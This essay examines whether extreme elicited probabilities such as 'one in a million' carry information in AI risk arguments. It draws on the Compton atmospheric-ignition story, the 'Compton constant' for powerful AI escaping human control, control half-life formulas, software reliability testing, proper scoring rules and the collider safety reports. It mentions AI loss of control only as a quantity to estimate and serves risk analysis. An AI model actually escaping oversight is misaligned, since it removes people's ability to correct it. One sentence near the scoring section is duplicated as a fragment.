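# Whether Judgments of One-in-a-Million Risks Carry Information in Arguments About AI

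## What a one-in-a-million judgment says and how it enters AI risk arguments

An elicited judgment is a probability obtained by asking someone, such as an engineer, a physicist or a professional forecaster, or more recently a language model acting as one. Other probabilities come from counting events, such as engine failures per flight, or from calculating with a well-tested theory. The events that worry people most about artificial intelligence (AI) have not happened, so researchers often have little to count and ask for judgments instead. Some of the answers are extreme, meaning below about 1 in 10,000 or above 9,999 in 10,000. It is unclear whether such answers carry information, meaning that a listener who hears "one in a million" instead of "one in a thousand" learns something about the risk and not only about the speaker.

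### Compton's three in a million

One such number, now a reference point for AI, goes back to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that a fission explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy from this fusion might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. The figure became public in 1959, in a Sunday-supplement article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told Buck that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth were more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated figure was "slightly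 less".

Compton would have stopped at three in a million, and the estimate was some unstated number just below that. An estimate so close to its own limit is suspect, and there are other reasons to doubt it. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) publishes the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe says in it that Compton had seen neither Bethe's own calculations nor the better ones that Emil Konopinski made later. When a radiation physicist repeated Buck's figure in the 1970s, Bethe replied in print: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

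The technical record supports Bethe on the physics. In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the rate at which nitrogen fusion would produce energy with the rate at which the heated air would lose it as radiation, and found that the loss was always greater. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the three called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor", which is not a probability. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported a recalculation by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which he directed. His staff assumed that nitrogen fuses far more easily than any measurement suggested and modelled a 375-megaton source in the air. The burning died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the source.

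Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, brought the story into the AI debate in 2025. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes Tegmark as saying that it is not enough for the companies building superintelligence to feel good about it: "They have to calculate the percentage."

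Engels and colleagues call the Compton story apocryphal and give the wartime estimate as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure. Horgan, summarizing the same interview, gives "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than Buck's. The largest and smallest versions circulating therefore differ by a factor of 90, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed. The precedent is also weaker than the name implies. Bethe reached his conclusion by calculating whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later supported it with their energy balance. There is no agreed calculation of either sort for the loss of control over AI, and Engels and colleagues note that expert guesses range from negligible to very likely.

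### Per use, per year, or neither

"One in a million" is incomplete unless someone specifies what it is a fraction of. People arguing about AI use the phrase for at least three quantities, and switching between them causes much confusion.

The simplest one-in-a-million judgment is a failure rate per use. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one of every million answers and answers a billion queries a day, its operator should expect about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. If the rate is really one in 100,000, the operator should expect about 10,000. A company could reasonably tolerate the lower number but not the higher one, or tolerate neither, but either way it could observe failures within a week.

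The probability of a catastrophe within a period is different. At one in a million per year, we would expect one catastrophe per million years on average. The chance of one in a given century is about 1 in 10,000, so observers will almost certainly see none.

Converting a failure rate into a yearly probability of catastrophe also requires knowing how often people use the system and how likely a single failure is to cause a catastrophe. If every failure were catastrophic, a system handling a billion queries a day would need a failure rate below roughly three in a billion billion to keep the yearly risk under one in a million. Nearly all failures are harmless or recoverable, so the true requirement is much looser. How much looser depends on the chance that a failure escalates, which people can usually estimate only by judgment.

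Engels and colleagues make a related point about time. Suppose that control over AI faces a test at regular intervals of length τ, and that each test carries the same probability p of losing control permanently. The probability of still having control at time t is then

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ),

and the time at which it falls to one half, which they call the control half-life, is

t½ = τ · ln(½) / ln(1 − p), or about 0.69 τ/p when p is small.

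If p is one in a million, the half-life is about 693,000 years with one test a year and 79 years with one test an hour. The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that the tests are independent, which is generous for a technology that changes every few months. Still, it shows that a government can learn very little from a Compton constant unless the time interval is specified.

The remaining quantity is confidence in a claim, which describes the person making the claim more than the system. An engineer might be 99 percent confident that a model's failure rate is below one in a million. Another month of clean test results could raise that confidence to 99.5 percent without changing the model. The two numbers don't combine into a single risk figure, because the engineer hasn't said how high the failure rate would be if the claim were false.

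Compton's figure of three in a million, if he gave it, was of this last type. It could only have been the probability that the physicists were wrong about the physics. Nitrogen behaves the same way in every explosion, so a bomb of that size either could ignite the air or could not, and a million repeated tests would all have had the same result.

### Why the argument needs small numbers at all

People use figures such as one in a million instead of "very unlikely" partly because they need a number to calculate expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. When the harm is very large, even a small probability can give a large expected loss. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-100,000 chance comes to 80,000. Anyone comparing expected losses with the cost of a safety measure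 therefore needs to get the probability's order of magnitude right.

The other reason is that AI researchers would like to borrow numerical limits from older industries. Engels and colleagues cite two American figures, a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for aircraft and a frequency of core damage below 10⁻⁴ per year for nuclear reactors. They present both as requirements, but "target" is probably the safer word, because the sources are a progress report on a government safety goal and a staff paper on the nuclear regulator's safety goals. The units also differ. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, kept up around the clock for a year, comes to nearly 9 percent, almost 900 times the reactor figure. A claim that a model meets "the standard of aviation" or "the standard of nuclear power" therefore means little unless the developer specifies the unit and the type of accident.

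Those industries at least have a method for reaching their numbers. Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the events that could lead to it, such as a pump failing, then the backup pump failing, then an operator misreading the gauge. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to apply this method to AI and acknowledges the obstacles. Engineers can break a power grid down into generators, transformers and breakers with known or modelled failure rates. A neural network can't be broken down that way, and it may fail in ways nobody included in the analysis. For rare and unprecedented harms, the paper therefore asks assessors to place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This avoids false precision,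 but an assessor still has to choose the band, and where failure data are missing, that choice is an elicited judgment. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, also rely on elicited judgments where data are missing.

### Chance, ignorance and the business of asking

Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Chance determines how the die lands, but the uncertainty about the three hidden sides comes from ignorance and would disappear if you turned the die over. Until then, the probability of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 (no more stars)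 to 4/6 (stars on every hidden side). It is sensible to answer "1/3" because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer hides this range.

The uncertainty about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere came entirely from missing knowledge, not from chance. In 1942, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, physicists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they could not rule ignition out, however small Bethe's estimate was. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to get the data, and fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. What physicists knew had changed a great deal since 1942, but the danger had stayed the same. Bethe's remark that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" is correct about chance, but it does not show that a physicist in early 1942, before anyone had done the calculations,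 would have been wrong to assign disaster a small probability.

CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk also comes mainly from ignorance. This seems right for catastrophic risks, but less so for everyday chatbot failures, which are common enough to count. If so, a one-in-a-million judgment about an AI catastrophe mostly reflects the expert's evidence. Two experts with different evidence can give different numbers without either making a mistake, and both should revise their numbers as they get more evidence.

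Elicitation is the procedure for getting a probability estimate from someone. It can be as casual as a question at a conference. In a careful elicitation, the organizer and the expert agree on the exact event and time period and review the relevant evidence. The expert then gives a probability or a range, and the organizer records the reasons. When there are several experts, the organizers need a way to combine their estimates. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panelists give estimates and reasons anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity keeps the most senior panelist from deciding the outcome. The estimates often end up closer together, but this doesn't show that they are accurate, since panelists may agree only because they have read the same few papers.

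### Three tests of a judgment

Whether an elicited number carries information is really several questions, and it helps to test for calibration, discrimination and sensitivity to evidence separately.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "1 percent" on a thousand occasions, the event should happen on about ten of them. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to more likely events, even if the probabilities themselves are too high or too low. Sensitivity to evidence means that the judgment moves in the right direction and by a sensible amount when somebody adds or removes a relevant fact.

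Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, can be used to calculate how much a sensible expert should change an estimate after new evidence. Suppose an expert gives a one-in-a-million chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and a test then produces a result that is ten times as likely if the ability exists as if it does not. The odds should rise tenfold, to about one in 100,000. An expert who stays at one in a million has ignored the test, while one who jumps to one in ten has overreacted by a factor of about 10,000 and may well have had no firm number in mind to begin with.

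A judgment can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in a town, and a forecaster there announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't separate wet days from dry ones and would not change if the forecaster looked out of the window. A safety engineer whose probabilities are all 100 times too high still ranks every hazard correctly, so the engineer's discrimination is excellent but calibration is poor. If the engineer also raises and lowers the estimates by the right factor as inspection reports arrive, the judgments pass on sensitivity as well but still fail on calibration. Someone who has memorized a correct ranking of hazards from a handbook passes on discrimination, but fails on sensitivity if they leave the ranking unchanged after hearing that a plant has removed its backup valve.

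Compton's case looks like a failure of sensitivity, at least on Bethe's telling. The calculations that settled the matter existed before the first bomb test, but Compton had not read them and was still haunted by the possibility when he spoke to Buck.

Which failure matters depends on how the judgment is used. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses. Weighing the costs and benefits of acting on a risk requires accurate probabilities, so calibration is essential. Setting priorities requires only a ranking, so discrimination is enough. Coordinating different groups may require only a placeholder that everyone accepts. They warn that numbers made for one of these purposes are easy to misapply in another. Much of the AI discussion seems open to that mistake. A figure that someone offers to draw attention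 to a problem, or to rank it against other problems, can end up being compared with a threshold from the nuclear industry, where a tenfold error reverses the verdict. Compton's stopping rule had the same weakness, because it required a judgment that was accurate at three in a million, and a physicist whose sense of such numbers was off by a factor of ten could not have applied it.

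## Why testing and scoring cannot confirm a tiny probability

An engineer can check a claim that a system fails once in a million uses by running the system and counting failures, but this takes millions of runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can ask how large p would have to be to make such a run surprising, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent. Setting

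(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99 percent confidence. If one failure occurs, the 95 percent bound requires about 4.7 million trials.

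The rule became known through medicine, where the statistician James Hanley proposed it in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole gallbladder and appendix operations. No patient in these series had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so a surgeon with 25 clean operations isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with 750. The limit is higher for the first surgeon because we have less evidence.

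Good systems can also fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5 percent chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To pass 95 percent of the time, a system would need a failure rate of about one in 58 million.

A chatbot operator handling a billion queries a day gets three million trials in under five minutes, and some statistical methods need fewer. Meeting the conditions behind the formula is harder. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists several: the test queries must match what users ask and how often, the judge must recognize failures, the trials must be independent or the analysis must allow for their dependence, and the results apply only to the version tested. Suppose a company tests 2,000 prompts, made up of 20 scenarios in 100 wordings each, and the wordings of a scenario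 always succeed or fail together. The company has then run only 20 independent trials, so the bound is about 14 percent instead of 0.15 percent.

Judging gets harder as the target failure rate shrinks. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, three million good answers produce 300 false alarms that someone has to review. If the judge also misses half of the real failures, three million clean verdicts support an upper bound on the failure rate of only two in a million. Zhao gives a far more modest example of a sensible claim, that a customer-support model should have a serious-failure rate below 2.5 percent per conversation, with 95 percent confidence. About 120 clean conversations would be enough for that, if they were independent and correctly judged.

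### A million years of testing

Software that controls aircraft would need much more testing. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the strict limit has some justification. By the rule of three, confirming that the software meets it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

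In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester should expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years. But a single failure is too little data to tell a good system from one ten times worse, and waiting for three failures would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

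They also looked at two shortcuts. One is to find and fix bugs, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Using data from six programs, they found that the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would allow. Testing also cannot confirm independence when joint failures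 are very rare. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the failures were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

They concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Engineers must either accept reliability targets low enough to test or give up on measuring whether they have met stricter ones. "Neither option is very appealing," they write. They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can process them quickly. A system that gets one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to handle it could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. Single answers from a chatbot come close to this exception because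 an operator can run millions of them in parallel, but nobody can run a million separate years to test a claim about the yearly probability of catastrophe.

### What a clean run says about the next one

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failure. Suppose the software fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and the observer starts with no idea what λ is, treating all values as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t₀ · e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this density gives

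P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When the future operating time t equals the time already observed without failure, t₀, the probability that the system will run for t without failing is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have even odds that a system will run for the next billion hours without failure, an observer must first see it do so for a billion hours.

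This is consistent with the rule of three, by which the same observer is 95 percent sure that λ is below 3/t₀. Many rates below that limit are still high enough to make a failure likely in the next t₀ hours. The exact odds depend on how one represents ignorance, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different conventions can give conflicting advice. Another common convention raises the chance of no failure in the next t₀ hours from 50 percent to about 71 percent. Littlewood and Strigini expected such objections and replied that none of them closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

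An observer can start with something better than ignorance, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that starting belief. In the paper's example, a system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. Before the test, one observer gave the system a 45.8 percent chance of surviving that long. A clean test raised the figure to 50 percent, which was enough for the observer to accept the system. The same problem applies to elicited judgments of all kinds. When an expert cites a clean test record in support of a one-in-a-million estimate, the estimate may come almost entirely from what the expert believed before seeing the record.

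Could other evidence justify so strong a belief? Littlewood and Strigini considered the main candidates:

- A development method may have a good record. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n projects the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12. Getting the chance of failure down to one in a million would take about a million successful projects, all similar to the new one.
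- Debugging has diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took nearly 12 times as much testing.
- A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but the description may not match the world.
- Small improvements to a trusted design work well for mechanical parts. In large software systems, a fix may eventually be as likely to add a fault as to remove one.

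Combining these sources helps, but in their view not nearly enough. They accepted that extremely reliable systems exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned this by operating many copies for years, and could not have known it when they installed the first one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reaffirmed their argument after twenty years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but these tests raised doubts about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. Formal methods had also improved, but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also corrected the common misreading that they had proposed a fixed limit, often given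 as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They said the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini said that if they were rewriting their paper, they would put more weight on confidence in claims. Good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, and gives little evidence of whether a faulty program fails once in a thousand uses or once in a million. Some practitioners they respected wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because choosing between two ways of certifying software requires judging which will probably lead to fewer accidents.

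, since the choice between two ways of certifying software is itself a bet on which will let through fewer accidents.

### Scoring forecasters

Forecasters can't run their events three million times, but they can answer many questions and be scored on them. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. The two most common proper rules for yes-or-no events are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats.

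If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected cost of the error per question is

Brier: (q − p)²

Log: p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| Forecast | True probability | Expected log cost (nats) | Expected Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.022 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00009 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 10⁻⁸ |
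| 0 | 1 in a million | infinite | 10⁻¹² |

A forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million is off by a factor of 100. Yet the expected penalty under the log score is about 230 times smaller than for saying 60 percent when the true probability is 70 percent. Under the Brier score, it is a million times smaller. If a tournament paid $1,000 per nat of log score, the hundredfold error would cost the forecaster about nine cents a question on average. At $1,000 per Brier point, it would cost a thousandth of a cent. These amounts are too small to give forecasters a financial reason to spend an afternoon on research.

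We also learn very little from the scores afterwards. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 on each of a thousand questions, another gives one in a million, and none of the events happens. The second forecaster's total log score is better by about 0.1 nats, which means the results were only 1.1 times as likely under the second set of forecasts as under the first. Slightly better guesses on a handful of ordinary questions would outweigh that difference.

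Earthquake forecasts are hard to tell apart by scoring even at probabilities much higher than one in a million. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared a forecast of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 3,000 over 10,000 cases. They declared a winner only when the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. It took more than 12 earthquakes for the higher forecast to win, or fewer than two for the lower. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, more than 12 earthquakes will occur only about one time in five, so 10,000 cases are usually too few to choose between forecasts that differ threefold.

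The choice of score still matters. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though zero means the event is impossible and 1 in 400 is only 2.5 times too high. Jewson recommends a score based on likelihood, which amounts to the log score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it severely penalizes forecasters when an event they considered nearly impossible happens. That is a good reason to use the log score, but the severe penalty applies only if the event happens.

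A forecaster who scores well on ordinary questions may still be poorly calibrated on very unlikely events. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of statistical model for British wind speeds and found that none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Training the models to do better on extremes made them worse overall. The result shows why calibration has to be checked in the range where it will be used, although the study tested weather models rather than people, and extreme winds are more common than one-in-a-million events.

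### Why refutation is cheap

Refuting extreme confidence takes far less data than confirming it. Suppose an expert makes 1,000 claims, giving each a one-in-a-million chance of being false, and one turns out to be false. If the expert's probabilities were right, the chance of at least one false claim was only about 1 in 1,000.

If such claims really fail once in a thousand times, exactly one failure in 1,000 claims is about 370 times as likely as it would be if the expert were right. One failure would therefore be strong evidence against the expert. A clean record would be only weak evidence for the expert, by a factor of 2.7. Psychologists have used this asymmetry to test people who say they are almost certain.

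Refutation also needs fewer assumptions. The rule of three breaks down when trials are dependent. But if 1,000 claims each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of those probabilities, 1 in 1,000, however closely the claims are linked. The critic must still count every claim searched, because someone who searches a billion such claims should expect to find about 1,000 failures even if every probability is correct. The critic must also be sure that the failure is real, since a fact-checker who errs once in a thousand checks will report a false failure in most batches of 1,000.

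Butler and Finelli noticed the same asymmetry in experiments on redundant software. Tests could show that a model of joint failures was wrong, but not that it was right for ultra-reliable systems: "negative results are possible, but never positive results."

### Events that can happen only once

Outcomes provide even less evidence about the probability of a single catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at one in a million and another puts it at one in ten. A safe year is only about 1.1 times as likely on the first expert's view as on the second's. A catastrophe would favour the second expert by a factor of 100,000, but there may be no survivors to score the forecasts.

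The lack of a test for a one-in-a-million estimate is not evidence against it, and doesn't show that the true risk is high or that one in ten is an equally reasonable estimate. Experience is still relevant, because if events that an expert called million-to-one keep happening, a listener has reason to distrust the expert's next such estimate, at least if the expert reached it in a similar way.

A small probability can also rest on indirect evidence. Physicists, for example, used calculations and laboratory measurements to rule out igniting the atmosphere. An expert who puts the chance of losing control over AI at one in a million needs an equally strong argument, because no record of outcomes will support that estimate.

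## The chance that the reasoning behind the number is wrong

If no record of outcomes can support a one-in-a-million estimate, the estimate has to rest on an argument, and arguments are sometimes wrong. In *Probing the improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how this affects very small probabilities. Their test case was a set of reports declaring particle accelerators safe.

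### How one in a billion becomes one in a million

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The scientists calculated this figure on the assumption that their own argument is sound.
2. The argument may contain a flaw that they missed, and the chance of this is usually much greater than one in a billion.
3. If there is a flaw, the disaster has some other probability, which the report doesn't give.
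4. The overall probability is therefore an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is.

With X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, this is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A), which is 10⁻⁹. Suppose a reader sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

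P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The reader's estimate is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

Beyond a certain point, lowering the calculated risk barely changes the reader's total unless the new work also makes a flaw less likely. If the scientists redid their sums and got one in a trillion, with the same chance of a flaw, the total would fall by about 0.1 percent. Even if they showed that the disaster is impossible, with P(X | A) = 0, the total would still be one in a million.

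If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in its reasoning is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value is higher. Allowing for such a flaw hardly changes ordinary probabilities, since an extra chance of one in 100,000 raises 10 percent to only 10.001 percent.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own reasoning. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take such reports at face value. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

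### How often arguments fail

Scientific arguments surely go wrong more than once in a billion times, but it is harder to say whether they go wrong once in a thousand times. Ord and colleagues cite a study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, which found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest mistakes, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

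Ord and colleagues base their estimate of arithmetic errors on hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

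An argument can also fail before anyone does the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues split its soundness into the adequacy of the theory (T), the adequacy of the model that applies the theory to the case (M), and the correctness of the calculation (C):

P(A) = P(T) · P(M | T) · P(C).

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 was a failure of modelling. Los Alamos designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons instead of the actual 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1946, physicists from the same weapons programme had correctly ruled out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

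None of this gives an error rate for a particular argument. Biomedical papers and drug charts are very different from nuclear physics, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be more reliable. Most rounding errors also would not make a safe experiment dangerous. The choice of comparison matters a great deal. One participant in the online exchange *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty* suspected that the two sides disagreed about how much confidence is ever justified simply because they had different sets of past judgments in mind.

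### The collider reports

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, critics feared that its collisions might produce a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could turn the planet into more of itself. In *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord quotes an official figure of about 1 in 50 million for a strangelet disaster.

The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have hit the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any accelerator can reach. But whatever a cosmic ray creates tends to fly off at great speed, while an accelerator's head-on collisions could leave something slow enough to be dangerous. In 1999, physicists assessing an older American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets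 they made would eventually end up in stars and blow them up, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to happen often. The physicists concluded the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, or 1.5 million times the estimated risk. But the argument could contain an error without a disaster happening, so possible errors would add more risk than the original estimate only if the chance of disaster, given an error, were above about 1 in 1.5 million.

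Max Tegmark, who later brought the Compton story into the AI debate, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so even if cosmic rays destroyed most planets, the remaining observers would still find their own intact. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using the Earth's age relative to that of other planets, and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

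Ord and colleagues take this case to show that experts can miss a significant flaw in an important safety argument. They are right, but this is the one case where somebody found the flaw, and the conclusion survived because the repaired estimate was lower than the 1999 one.

In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a more robust case about black holes, using three arguments. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it should also be unable to shed its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stop inside the Earth. If both arguments failed, the long lives of dense stars would still rule out black holes that could eat the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues praise this design because one mistake is unlikely to undermine all three arguments, but they don't think it is enough.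 To keep the expected deaths below 1,000 with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A listener's own probability of disaster can't be that low unless the listener has equally strong reason to trust everything the physics depends on, though the figure may be a fair result of the physics itself.

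### One percent doubt about a one-in-a-million claim

Software engineers reached a similar result from a practical problem. In the early 1990s British regulators had to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which relied partly on software to shut it down in an emergency. The shutdown system was originally required to fail at most once in every 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs it to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be sufficient, and the regulators accepted that.

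In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that, at one stage of the process, people were reasonably confident that the software's chance of failure was below one in 10,000, so they would claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as true. Bishop and colleagues asked when this step is legitimate.

Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails on a demand. An expert is confident to degree 1 − x that p is no higher than y, and says nothing more. The expert's probability of failure on the next demand is the average of p over everything the expert thinks possible. To find the highest average consistent with the stated belief, put p as high as it can go in each case:

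- With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and p is at most y.
- With probability x the claim is false, and p could be as high as 1, which means that the system always fails.

The average is then

y · (1 − x) + 1 · x = x + y − xy.

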